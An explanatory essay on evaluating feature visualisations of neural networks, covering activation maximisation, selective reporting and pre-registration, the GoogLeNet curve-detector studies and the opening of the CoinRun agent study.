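# Evaluating feature visualisations of neural networks and guarding against selective reporting

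## What a feature visualisation is and where selection enters

A feature visualisation is an image, or a set of images, meant to show what some part of a neural network responds to. Researchers make them mostly for networks that classify photographs. Such a network processes an image through a series of layers, each containing many units. A unit can be a single neuron, which responds to one patch of the image, or a channel, which is one filter that the network applies across the whole image. For every image the unit outputs a number, its activation, which is high when the unit responds strongly. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each unit responds to, by adjusting millions of connection weights until the network labels its training photographs well. People can learn almost nothing about what a unit responds to by reading these weights, so a picture seems like an easier way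 to find out.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea of feature visualisation to neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a cat's visual cortex while the cat viewed images on a screen, and found a cell that fired for bars of light at certain positions and angles. The same experiment is much easier on an artificial network, because a researcher can read every activation exactly and repeat the measurement at will.

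There are two common ways to get the picture. A researcher can run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, which are called dataset examples. Or the researcher can use activation maximisation, in which a program builds a synthetic image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. The best-known guide to this method is *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill. It studies GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, counts this line of work among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings.

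### Activation maximisation, step by step

The program starts with an image of random noise and feeds it to the network. Calculus then gives, for every pixel and colour, the direction in which a small change would raise the unit's activation. This set of directions is the gradient. The program nudges every pixel a little that way, feeds in the new image, and repeats. With a(x) for the activation on image x, and ε for the size of the step:

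next image = x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Feature visualisation uses nearly the same arithmetic as training a network, but it changes the image instead of the weights.

The method fails when done this simply. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made this way for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier called CaffeNet. The image activates the output strongly and the network labels it a bell pepper, but a person sees only coloured static. Olah and colleagues got the same kind of noise and do not fully understand it. They suspect it comes partly from the operations that shrink the image between layers, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

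The usual cure is a regulariser, a constraint that keeps the image readable. In its simplest form it is a penalty R(x) that grows as the image becomes more like static, and the program then looks for

the image x that maximises a(x) − λ · R(x)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. A popular penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that static scores high and smooth areas score low. Other regularisers work without an explicit penalty. The program may blur the image slightly at each step, or shift, rotate and rescale it at random, so that only patterns which survive small movements can build up. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5 per cent. They also had the program adjust spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours in place of raw pixels.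 That made the images look much better, and they could not tell whether it merely sped up the search or also steered it to different results.

In the formula, a(x) can stand for one neuron at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer, or the score for a class such as "dog". For a class, a program can maximise either the raw score or the probability that the network calculates from all the raw scores. It can raise the probability of "dog" by suppressing every other class without adding anything doglike. Olah and colleagues preferred raw scores because they gave images "of better visual quality". Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the raw score for hartebeest, an antelope, is likely to activate the impala output too, so it may not show what is particular to hartebeest. They favour the logarithm of the probability, which they can derive from a statistical model.

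### Between noise and photographs

Olah and colleagues place regularisers on a spectrum from none to the strictest possible. Using none produces noise. Dataset examples are at the strict end, because the image must be one that already exists. A weak regulariser lets the program find what really drives the unit, but the image may look nothing like the network's usual inputs. A strong one produces realistic images but lets in misleading correlations. For example, if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, we can't tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible.

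Dataset examples can also mislead because researchers often print only the nine photographs with the highest activations, and all nine may show the same one of several things that the unit responds to. Taking every photograph above some threshold does not solve this. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that when high activations are rare, most of the photographs above the threshold are only just above it. A slightly different threshold can then add or remove many photographs and change what the unit seems to mean.

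Learned priors lie between the two ends. A researcher trains a second network to generate realistic images and searches only among its outputs. The resulting pictures look the most like photographs, but nobody can be sure which parts of them come from the unit and which from the generator. Zhou and colleagues argue that the problem is general. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is mathematically the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as an assumption about what images look like, which the researcher has put in by hand. A penalty on roughness will give smooth pictures whether or not the unit responds to smoothness.

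Even a perfect search can produce a misleading image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell an example by the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a unit responds to random static, and responds more strongly the more probable the static is. Its strongest response is then to the single most probable image, which is the average one, a plain grey square. But real static would practically never look like that. If each of d pixel values varies independently with standard deviation 1, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from the grey square. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, d is 150,528 and the distance is about 388.

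Newer methods change this trade-off but don't remove it. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that established methods still produce repetitive patterns and irrelevant details on modern networks. Their method matches the network's activation statistics for real photographs instead of maximising activation.

### Units with more than one meaning

A single image shows at most one aspect of what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues give the example of unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. The ordinary synthetic image has eyes and downward curves, and a reader would guess that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. To check such guesses, they generated several images at once and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them.

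The term works on how filters respond together. For each image the program computes a Gram matrix, whose entry (i, j) multiplies the response of filter i by the response of filter j at every position and adds up the products. The matrix records which patterns occur together and ignores where they occur. Two images with Gram matrices G and H, each read as one long list of numbers, have the similarity

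(G · H) / (‖G‖ ‖H‖)

and the diversity term is minus the sum of this similarity over all pairs of images. The program maximises it together with the activations. For unit 143 some of the new images had no eyes, and one had curves that bent upward. The better guess was fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly agreed, and among them was a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble dog fur.

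A diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from one another, can introduce unrelated things such as eyes, and the researcher has to decide how strongly to weight it. Changing the seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) is no substitute, because Nguyen and colleagues report that runs from different starting images often converge to similar results. Similar images from different seeds therefore do not prove that a unit responds to only one kind of thing.

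For some units the diverse images have no common theme. Unit 55 in a later layer responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they led Olah and colleagues to doubt that neurons are the right things to visualise. Much current work uses sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary and rebuilds the activations from those features. Like other dictionary-learning methods, it rests on the assumption, stated in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), that sparse combinations of unknown features explain the dense activations. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning even where the units have several.

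Researchers still have to find out what each autoencoder feature means, and they use the earlier visualisation method to do so. *SALVE* (2025) visualises autoencoder features by starting from random noise, penalising extreme pixel values and total variation, and randomly transforming the image at each step. The autoencoder also adds choices, such as the random seed. Barez and colleagues list features that change from seed to seed among its failure modes.

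### Where the researcher chooses

By the time an image reaches print, somebody has made at least six choices.

| Choice | Some of the options | What Olah and colleagues disclosed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any trained network, at any stage of training | GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet |
| Unit | Thousands of neurons and channels, and any combination of them | Layer and number for their examples, and an appendix with every channel from layer 3a to layer 5b |
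| Objective | Neuron, channel, layer, class score | The channel objective for most images |
| Regulariser | Penalties, random transformations, learned priors | A full list of settings |
| Seed | Any starting noise | A start from random noise |
| Printed image | Any result of the choices above | A note that the images of random directions were "hand-picked for interpretability" |

This is a lot of disclosure by the standards of the field, and it changes what a reader can conclude. For example, a direction is a weighted mixture of units, and earlier researchers had disagreed about whether random mixtures are as meaningful as single units. Olah and colleagues write that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units. They state in the caption that they hand-picked the images, so a reader knows that the images prove only that some interpretable directions exist. They base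 their claim about how often such directions occur on their experience, without a count.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* names four highlights for each layer from 4a to 5a, among them palm trees, billiard balls, sombreros and dog snouts. A reader who saw only those 24 would think the network remarkably tidy. But the appendix also shows all the other channels. According to its comments, units that react to several unrelated concepts begin to appear at layer 4d, and at layer 5b the images become "mostly nonsensical collages". In its 2017 announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization*, Google Research said the method could show what "every neuron" in the network detects, and illustrated this with grids sorted into edges, textures, patterns and so on. The grids are accurate, but the layer 5b collages do not fit that description of the network.

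Three years later, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, also in Distill, more modestly compared a feature visualisation to a variable name in a computer program, a handy label that does not capture everything the neuron does. How someone picked the picture matters less if it is only a label, but a reader who sees a sharp picture of a dog's head will probably take it as a finding about the neuron.

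### One in ten, twenty times

A small calculation shows how much the picking can matter. Suppose a procedure is uninformative, in the sense that its images have nothing to do with what the unit responds to, but one image in ten looks striking by luck. A researcher who makes one image has a 10 per cent chance of a striking one. The chance that twenty independent tries all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance of at least one striking image is

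1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Seven tries are enough for better than even odds. Görgün and colleagues time MACO, a leading method, at 23 to 28 seconds per image, so even twenty tries would take less than ten minutes.

An informative procedure, by comparison, might give a striking image half the time. If each researcher makes one image and prints it whatever it looks like, the informative procedure is five times as likely to produce a striking one (0.5 against 0.1). If each makes twenty and prints the best, the informative procedure almost always produces a striking image, and the uninformative one does so 88 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.14, so the printed picture provides almost no evidence that the procedure is informative. The researcher can fix this by reporting how many of the twenty images were striking, because the informative procedure would give about ten and the uninformative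 one about two.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which is roughly fair for twenty different units but less so for twenty seeds on one unit, because seeds often converge. The 10 per cent rate is also invented. The true rate for a given method has to be measured, by drawing units at random and rating all of them. Zhou and colleagues come close to this. Their paper prints two features that look like a heart and a wing, but its stronger evidence comes from 100 features drawn at random from those with high activations. Four people and two AI models rated the images without knowing which method had made them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the human raters gave the new method an average of 2.92 and MACO an average of 1.92.

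Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied whether readers can detect selective reporting after the fact. They examined counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned 10,000 euros more", rather than feature visualisations. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best one available by the provider's own criterion. In one experiment, they barred a program from mentioning sensitive features such as sex and compared it with an unrestricted version over many seeds. The restriction should have made the explanations longer, and therefore worse, but variation between seeds was large enough to hide the restriction's effect, and the restricted explanations were shorter in 25 of 100 paired comparisons.

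Hinns and colleagues point out that a provider can look at all the explanations before choosing the selection criterion. Rerunning the published code then proves that it could have produced the published result, but doesn't show how many other results the provider discarded. Much the same reasoning applies to synthetic images, which also depend on seeds and settings that nobody else sees. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers declare their seeds in advance.

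### Methods tuned until the images look right

Even if a researcher applies one fixed method to every unit, with one seed each, selection has already occurred earlier, during the method's development. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, an essay from a research group, describes two loops. In the inner loop, a program adjusts pixels until the activation is high. In the outer loop, researchers adjust the program (its penalties, transformations and step sizes) and keep a change if it makes the images easier to understand. Olah and colleagues are open about this, and the subtitle of *VITAL* describes its visualisations as "more understandable".

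The essay compares this to statistics. The network corresponds to the data, the visualisation method corresponds to the analysis, and the feeling that an image makes sense corresponds to the threshold for a significant result. A psychologist who kept changing the analysis until the result was significant could not present that result as a test of the hypothesis. Likewise, images from a method tuned for intelligibility cannot test whether networks learn intelligible features. They show the most intelligible side of each unit. Tuning may also remove patterns that matter. Researchers treat high-frequency patterns as noise and try to remove them, but the essay warns that nobody has conclusively shown these patterns to be absent from real photographs and useless to classifiers.

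This argument seems right about the general claim that networks are intelligible, but weaker about particular units. Tuning a method to suppress static does not make it draw fur for unit 143 and balls for another unit. If the images differ between units in ways that predict new activations, the tuning cannot easily explain that. The checkerboards in the gradient also give an independent reason to think that some of the noise is an artefact. The essay defends the practice as exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses, but objects to passing off the results as confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis by a procedure fixed in advance.

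The standard tool for keeping the two apart is pre-registration, in which the researcher publicly records the hypotheses, the procedure and the rule for deciding the outcome before seeing the results. According to the essay, feature visualisation has no culture of doing this. The rest of AI research is not much better, and *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that the field's publication venues do not require it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that pre-registration is needed more when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, because expense discourages researchers from trying variants until something works. This answers the objection that pre-registration makes little sense for such experiments. Researchers can still explore freely as long as they label the work as exploratory.

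*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that pre-registration protects against abuse only if the data do not exist when the researcher commits. A released network already exists and anyone can rerun it as often as they like, so a researcher could look first and register later. For language models, the paper's answer is to preregister for the next model. For visualisations, a researcher could register a method and then apply it to a network trained afterwards, or let an outsider draw the units and seeds.

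Pre-registration can still be useful without such safeguards. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of autoencoder features in Gemma, a language model. Its hypotheses, analysis and decision rule were frozen before anyone inspected the measurements, and the result was the opposite of the prediction. The public record includes the one revision to the plan. Outsiders have to trust that nobody looked at the measurements early, but a researcher who was steering the analysis would probably not have steered it towards a result that contradicted the prediction.

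### Leavitt and Morcos's obstacles and remedy

Leavitt and Morcos argue that these worries share an underlying cause, which is that interpretability researchers rarely state falsifiable hypotheses. Several other problems make this worse. Researchers do not check whether the property they visualise matters to what the network does. Evocative pictures give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they are accurate. Few researchers measure anything, so they see what they expected to see in the images. Methods meant to help people are often not tested in controlled experiments on people.

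Leavitt and Morcos identify three assumptions that readers make without noticing when they see a picture of a single unit: that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. The evidence against the second is fairly good, and it suggests that a unit can have a clear meaning but matter little to the task. One group of researchers found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When another group later switched it off, the model's ability to detect sentiment barely declined. Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a penalty on units that respond to particular classes, and accuracy fell little.

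They recommend stating specific, falsifiable hypotheses, being most sceptical of the pictures that feel most intuitive, quantifying results, and testing on humans whatever is meant to help humans. They illustrate the first recommendation with four hypotheses, ordered from weakest to strongest. No experiment could refute the weakest, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. The second predicts that such neurons exist. It could fail, but confirming it would mean little, since nobody has stated how many to expect by chance. The third predicts that removing these neurons lowers accuracy. The fourth predicts that removing neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and it is paired with the rival hypothesis that removing directions spread across many units lowers accuracy more. In slides for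 a 2021 tutorial, also titled *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt (2021) list verbosity as the only drawback of the fourth hypothesis.

Claims about the fur unit could follow the same progression. The weakest is "Unit 143 has something to do with dogs". One of the strongest would be the prediction that close-ups of fur without heads activate the unit more than heads without visible fur, and that removing the unit harms the recognition of furry animals more than removing a random unit from the same layer. The synthetic image suggests this test but cannot replace it. Leavitt and Morcos likewise say that one method may provide the intuition while other methods test it. Six years later, Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible.

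These arguments suggest five criteria for judging a visualisation. The first is prediction, which means that someone who has seen the images should be able to say how the unit will respond to new inputs. In a stricter version, a person labels a neuron's images without knowing their activations. The second is comparison with a baseline, because a score means little unless we know how well people do with no images or with plain photographs. The third is stability, which is tested by repeating runs with new seeds or newly trained networks. The fourth is a known answer. If an experimenter has planted a fault in the network, they can check whether the visualisation reveals it. The fifth is disclosed selection, which means telling readers how many units, settings and runs there were, what rule was used to choose the printed ones, and where to find the rest.

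## The curve detectors: one family of neurons tested in several ways

The synthetic images for ten neurons in layer 3b of GoogLeNet show arcs, each at a different angle. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published a long article in Distill that checked these images against other evidence to see whether the neurons really detect curves. They had expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

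They chose curves partly for convenience. Almost everyone accepts that the first layers of an image classifier contain edge detectors, while many researchers doubted that later layers contain detectors for ears or cars. Curve detectors fall between the two. Curves are also easy to draw, and layer 3b is close enough to the input that a researcher can trace a neuron's connections back to the pixels. Earlier the same year, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had summarised the case for curve detectors in seven short arguments in *Zoom In* and promised details later.

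### Four claims in one sentence

"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things. Cammarata and colleagues split it into four claims and looked for evidence on each.

| Claim | What it means | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve itself makes the neuron respond, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves | Synthetic images, and tracing responses back to the previous layer |
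| Generality | The neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Drawn curves |
| Purity | The neuron has no meaningful second function | Photographs from the whole range of activations, labelled blind |
| Family | The neurons together cover curves at every orientation | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |

One of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a neuron that responded to every curve and also to cat faces would have generality without purity. "Causality" is also narrower here than a reader might expect, since it covers what makes the neuron respond but not whether the neuron affects the network's final answer. Testing for that effect would require a removal experiment of the kind Leavitt and Morcos proposed.

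### Synthetic images and photographs

The team did its most detailed work with photographs on neuron 379 in layer 3b (3b:379). Activation maximisation produced curves for the curve neurons every time, even with a diversity term. If a neuron had responded about equally to curves and to something else, the images would probably have shown both. An accidental correlation in the photographs can't explain the curves, because the program changes the image only to raise the activation or to satisfy the regulariser.

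But a synthetic image only shows what activates a neuron most. A neuron could respond strongly to curves and weakly to something else that never appears in these images. To check for this, the team sampled photographs from the whole range of activations. They used the neuron's value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, because it also shows how far the neuron is from responding. For 3b:379, this value averages about −200 and is above zero in only 11 per cent of cases. Strong activations are much rarer, since the frequency falls exponentially as activation increases.

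The photographs changed gradually along this range. The highest activations came from curves like the one in the synthetic image. Weakly positive activations came from curves that were too flat, at a slightly wrong angle or otherwise defective. Activations around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees off.

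Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so from these photographs alone, the neuron could be a clock detector. To check, the team traced its responses back one layer. The neuron's value, before negative values are set to zero, is a weighted sum of the activations in layer 3a, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives the exact contribution of each 3a neuron. When the team rendered these contributions as an image, they saw curves.

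### Labelling without seeing the activations

Next, Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 images without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. The team had drawn a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation so that the rare strong responses were well represented. A "curve" had to cross most of the picture at an orientation similar to the synthetic image's. An "imperfect curve" had at least one significant defect, an "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees away from that orientation, and any image without a curve was "unrelated". The four groups separated cleanly by activation.

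This deals with part of Leavitt and Morcos's worry that researchers see what they expect, because a high activation could not lead Cammarata to label a vague smudge as a curve. But he knew the hypothesis. He was also the only labeller, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed with him.

The neuron also responded to many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves of either kind. The team traced these responses too, and found subtle curves in many of the images. Cammarata reported that after looking at hundreds of curves he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team concluded that in such cases the neuron detects curves better than a person does.

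This may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the blind labels. The tracing was done after the comparison, and it is not independent of the question in dispute. The traced image consists of whatever the 3a neurons respond to, and *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues) reports that the 3b curve detectors get their input mainly from earlier curve and line detectors. An image built from what those earlier detectors respond to would tend to contain curves, whatever had activated them. A second blind labeller, with more time per image and regular breaks, would have been a better check.

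### Why the strongest activations mislead

Most studies of neurons look only at the images with the highest activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem using six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a neuron responds only to the first three, both "pet" and "animal" fit every picture that activates it. Only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which do not activate it, show that "animal" is wrong.

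Images that activate a neuron moderately can also differ in kind from those that activate it most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50, another image classifier, that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that low and high activations of the same neuron need different kinds of explanation. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the sentences that most activate a neuron in the language model BERT can share a simple pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another.

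Sampling the whole range avoids these traps but creates a new problem, which is how much weight to give each part of it. If every image counts equally, strong activations hardly matter. They are so rare for 3b:379 that they are invisible on a plot of how often each activation occurs. Cammarata and colleagues therefore also weighted each activation by its size. The average activation is

E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

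where p(a) is the share of cases with activation a, and each term in the sum is the contribution of that level. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for 890 out of 1,000 images, 10 for another 100, and 300 for the last ten. The last ten are 1 per cent of the images, but they contribute 3,000 of the total of 4,000, or 75 per cent.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the contribution for 3b:379. The other 45 per cent comes from images with the other two labels. The team attributes this share to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, but it is a lot to explain as error. The 55 per cent figure supports the claim that 3b:379 responds mainly to curves, and is consistent with purity but doesn't establish it.

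It is also unclear whether responses should be weighted by size. Oikarinen and Weng measured importance more directly. They set one neuron at a time in ResNet-50 to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The 100 images with the highest activations, out of 50,000, accounted for about 1.5 per cent of a neuron's total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31 per cent on average, but only 12 to 17 per cent in the early part of the network. Curve detectors are in the early part of GoogLeNet, so if that network is similar, their weak responses could matter more than the 55 per cent figure suggests.

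### The missing precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve is a common way to evaluate detectors such as spam filters. It shows, for every possible threshold, the detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and its recall (the share of real cases that set off an alarm). Cammarata and colleagues explain that they left this curve out because the recall figures would mostly have measured their own labelling errors.

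An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 image patches contain a clear curve at the right angle, and that the neuron responds strongly to all 100 and to nothing else. Its true recall is 100 per cent. Now suppose the labeller finds all the real curves but wrongly labels just 2 per cent of the other patches as curves. That adds 1,998 false curves, none of which activate the neuron. The measured recall is 100 out of 2,098, or about 5 per cent.

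So the omission was reasonable, although nobody knows what share of real curves 3b:379 misses in photographs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a better way to find out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They faced the same problem with paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who gave a wrong label about 13 per cent of the time. To measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of a concept across all images, they showed the raters mostly the images that would affect the result most, corrected for this selection afterwards, and combined several ratings of each image using an estimated error rate. This cut the cost of their study from a projected $108,000 to $720.

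### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Because clear curves are rare in photographs, the team also made its own test images. They rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron. The neuron's activation faded as the curve turned away from its preferred angle, and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. This supports the claim that the neurons form a family, responding to the same feature at different angles.

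The researchers then drew curves from scratch, varying their orientation and curvature. Each neuron responded most strongly to curves resembling the one in its synthetic image, with responses reaching 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. These results are the best evidence for generality. They also meet the prediction criterion fairly well, because researchers can use the synthetic image to predict which drawings should activate the neuron.

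The team also used the drawings to test a rival explanation, that curve neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. This seemed possible because the neurons tolerate a wide range of radii and respond a little even to straight edges, which are curves with an infinite radius. The team tried angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded somewhat when either line matched the tangent of its curve, and most when both did, at the angle that looks most like the curve. When the team rounded the corner off in steps, the peak response rose with every step. This increase would be unexpected if the neurons detected oriented shapes in general.

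The drawings also showed a weakness. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The detectors therefore generalise across broad changes, but only inconsistently across small ones.

### How well the family claim has lasted

*Zoom In* said that the curve detectors together cover the full 360 degrees. But the longer article reported two large gaps and some smaller ones in the coverage of the 3b neurons, and suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help to fill the gaps.

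Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for curve detectors at the angles missing from the known family. Gorton found features that closely matched the known curve neurons, and others that responded to curves at the missing angles. One double curve neuron split mostly into two single-curve features and a remaining double one, which shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. To avoid relying on the strongest activations, Gorton sampled photographs from ten evenly spaced bands of activation. Gorton also says that the results are examples that seem representative, but that the paper does not defend this systematically.

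In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, reinterpret both sets of detectors. An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents each feature by a single direction among the activations. Theirs can use a block of several directions for one feature, and a single block responded to curves at every orientation, with the position within the block encoding the angle. They broke down the block's response to drawn curves into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three waves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. The wave that repeats twice is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, and Fel and colleagues think this wave explains why some curve neurons respond to both.

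On this view, the network represents orientation as one continuous quantity, which the ten neurons sample coarsely. The finding that 3b:379 responds to curves would still hold, but a neuron could pass a long series of tests without being the natural unit to describe.

### Small claims and picked examples

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues defend this narrow style of research on the grounds that its claims are falsifiable. They argue that it is easier to say something both precise and true about a circuit, by which they mean a few features and the weights that connect them, than about a whole network. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. They accept that these claims are much smaller than claims about a model's behaviour, and hope that researchers can eventually build the large claims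 out of small ones.

The curve circuit is their main example. The weights from an early curve detector to a 3b detector with the same orientation form a 5 by 5 grid, and the positive ones lie along the shape of the curve. The 3b neuron therefore responds when there are small curves tangent to the large one along its length. Early detectors for opposing curves have negative weights, so they suppress the response. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this explanation to set the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand, without training. These neurons responded to drawn curves much like the trained ones over a range of sizes and orientations, which would be hard to achieve with a badly wrong explanation. However, "much like" is a loose standard, and *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand.

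According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), mechanistic research now comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than other interpretability research, but most of its hypotheses are only weakly to moderately falsifiable. Firmer claims would need a stable unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for failure. The curve work comes closer to meeting these requirements than most, although the results on blocks raise a question about whether the unit is stable.

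Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in 2023. A network has so many neurons and weights that it contains a vast number of small subnetworks. Olah and colleagues had picked out a few that seemed to make sense and explained how they worked, without correcting for the number of hypotheses they could have tried. Casper called the curve circuit a great hypothesis, but thought that picking neurons and weights that seem to fit together and then telling a story about them was a poor way to reach conclusions. Other researchers had got networks to perform tasks just by deleting the weights that did not help, so finding a subnetwork that appears to do something is not impressive by itself.

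How much this matters depends on whether the evidence used to pick the neurons is the same as the evidence offered for them. Suppose the test is whether a neuron's response to drawn curves peaks within 22.5 degrees of the angle in its synthetic image. A neuron that had nothing to do with curves would pass one time in eight by luck. The first five layers of GoogLeNet contain 1,056 neurons, so about 132 would pass, and a researcher could choose ten of them and announce a family. But if the researcher picks ten neurons from their synthetic images first, and draws the curves afterwards, the chance that all ten pass by luck is

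(1/8)^10 ≈ 1 in a billion

assuming that the neurons are independent.

The real order of events was closer to the second case. Chris Olah noticed the family in mid-2018 and then began to build the tests. The researchers expanded the tests over the following months and decided for themselves which neurons counted as curve detectors and which belonged in other groups, so this was not a confirmatory study. But the responses were so strong, and changed so regularly with the angle, that the effect would remain after any reasonable correction for multiple hypotheses. Casper more or less agrees, and counts the curve study among those thorough enough to leave little room for plausible doubt.

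He instead doubts its wider importance. People can easily guess how a curve detector might work, but they use neural networks for problems whose solutions they can't guess. He would rather see interpretability methods tried on practical problems, such as finding faults planted in a network.

The objection about picking is much stronger against a broader claim in *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues say that thousands of hours of studying neurons have led them to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable. One well-tested neuron is enough to prove that curve detectors exist in GoogLeNet, but a claim about the typical neuron is a claim about a proportion. The curve study can't support it, because it covers only ten of roughly 10,000 neurons, and those were chosen for being easy to study. The team also picked the essay's two other worked examples, a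 dog-head detector and a family that responds to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They cite the polysemantic unit 55 as a counterexample.

A random sample of neurons would give an estimate of the share that are understandable, and it need not be large. If only 90 per cent were understandable, the chance that 29 random neurons all passed would be 0.9^29, or just under 5 per cent, so that result would be decent evidence for a higher rate. The obstacle is the time each neuron takes. Cammarata and colleagues say that they understood the basics of curve neurons at first glance and that months of work confirmed this. If first impressions are usually that accurate, a researcher could write down a guess for each of 29 random neurons and test it on new images, with a small fraction of the effort that went into the curve neurons.

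## The CoinRun agent: model edits and ratings repeated over runs

The evidence on curve detectors concerns what makes a neuron respond, not whether the neuron affects what the network does. Later in 2020, Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and three colleagues at OpenAI published an article in Distill that tested effects on behaviour in a network that plays CoinRun. Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced this simple platform game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left and has to reach a coin at the far right, avoiding buzzsaws, moving enemies and pits of lava. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin. A program generates every level from a seed, so researchers can count successes and failures over as many new levels as they like.

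The network learned to play by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which updates make rewarded actions more likely. It has no memory. At each step it receives one 64 by 64 pixel image and outputs a probability for each of nine actions. It also outputs a value, which estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted by 0.1 per cent for each step remaining. After about 2 billion steps of training, it failed fewer than one in a hundred levels.

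### Clouds of colour

Activation maximisation hardly worked on this network. Hilton and colleagues compared the network with GoogLeNet by visualising the first three channels of a layer in each. Channel order in a trained network is arbitrary, so taking the first three is a simple way to avoid picking units that look good. The first layers gave comparable images. In the middle layers, GoogLeNet gave the usual detailed pictures, but the CoinRun network gave "only featureless clouds of color".

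The team then tried to make the method work. They made the random shifts larger and smaller, and penalised the extreme colours that kept appearing. They changed the objective and maximised mixtures of channels instead of single ones. They also retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, added noise to its images, and briefly tried training it on images designed to fool it. None of these changes noticeably improved the pictures.

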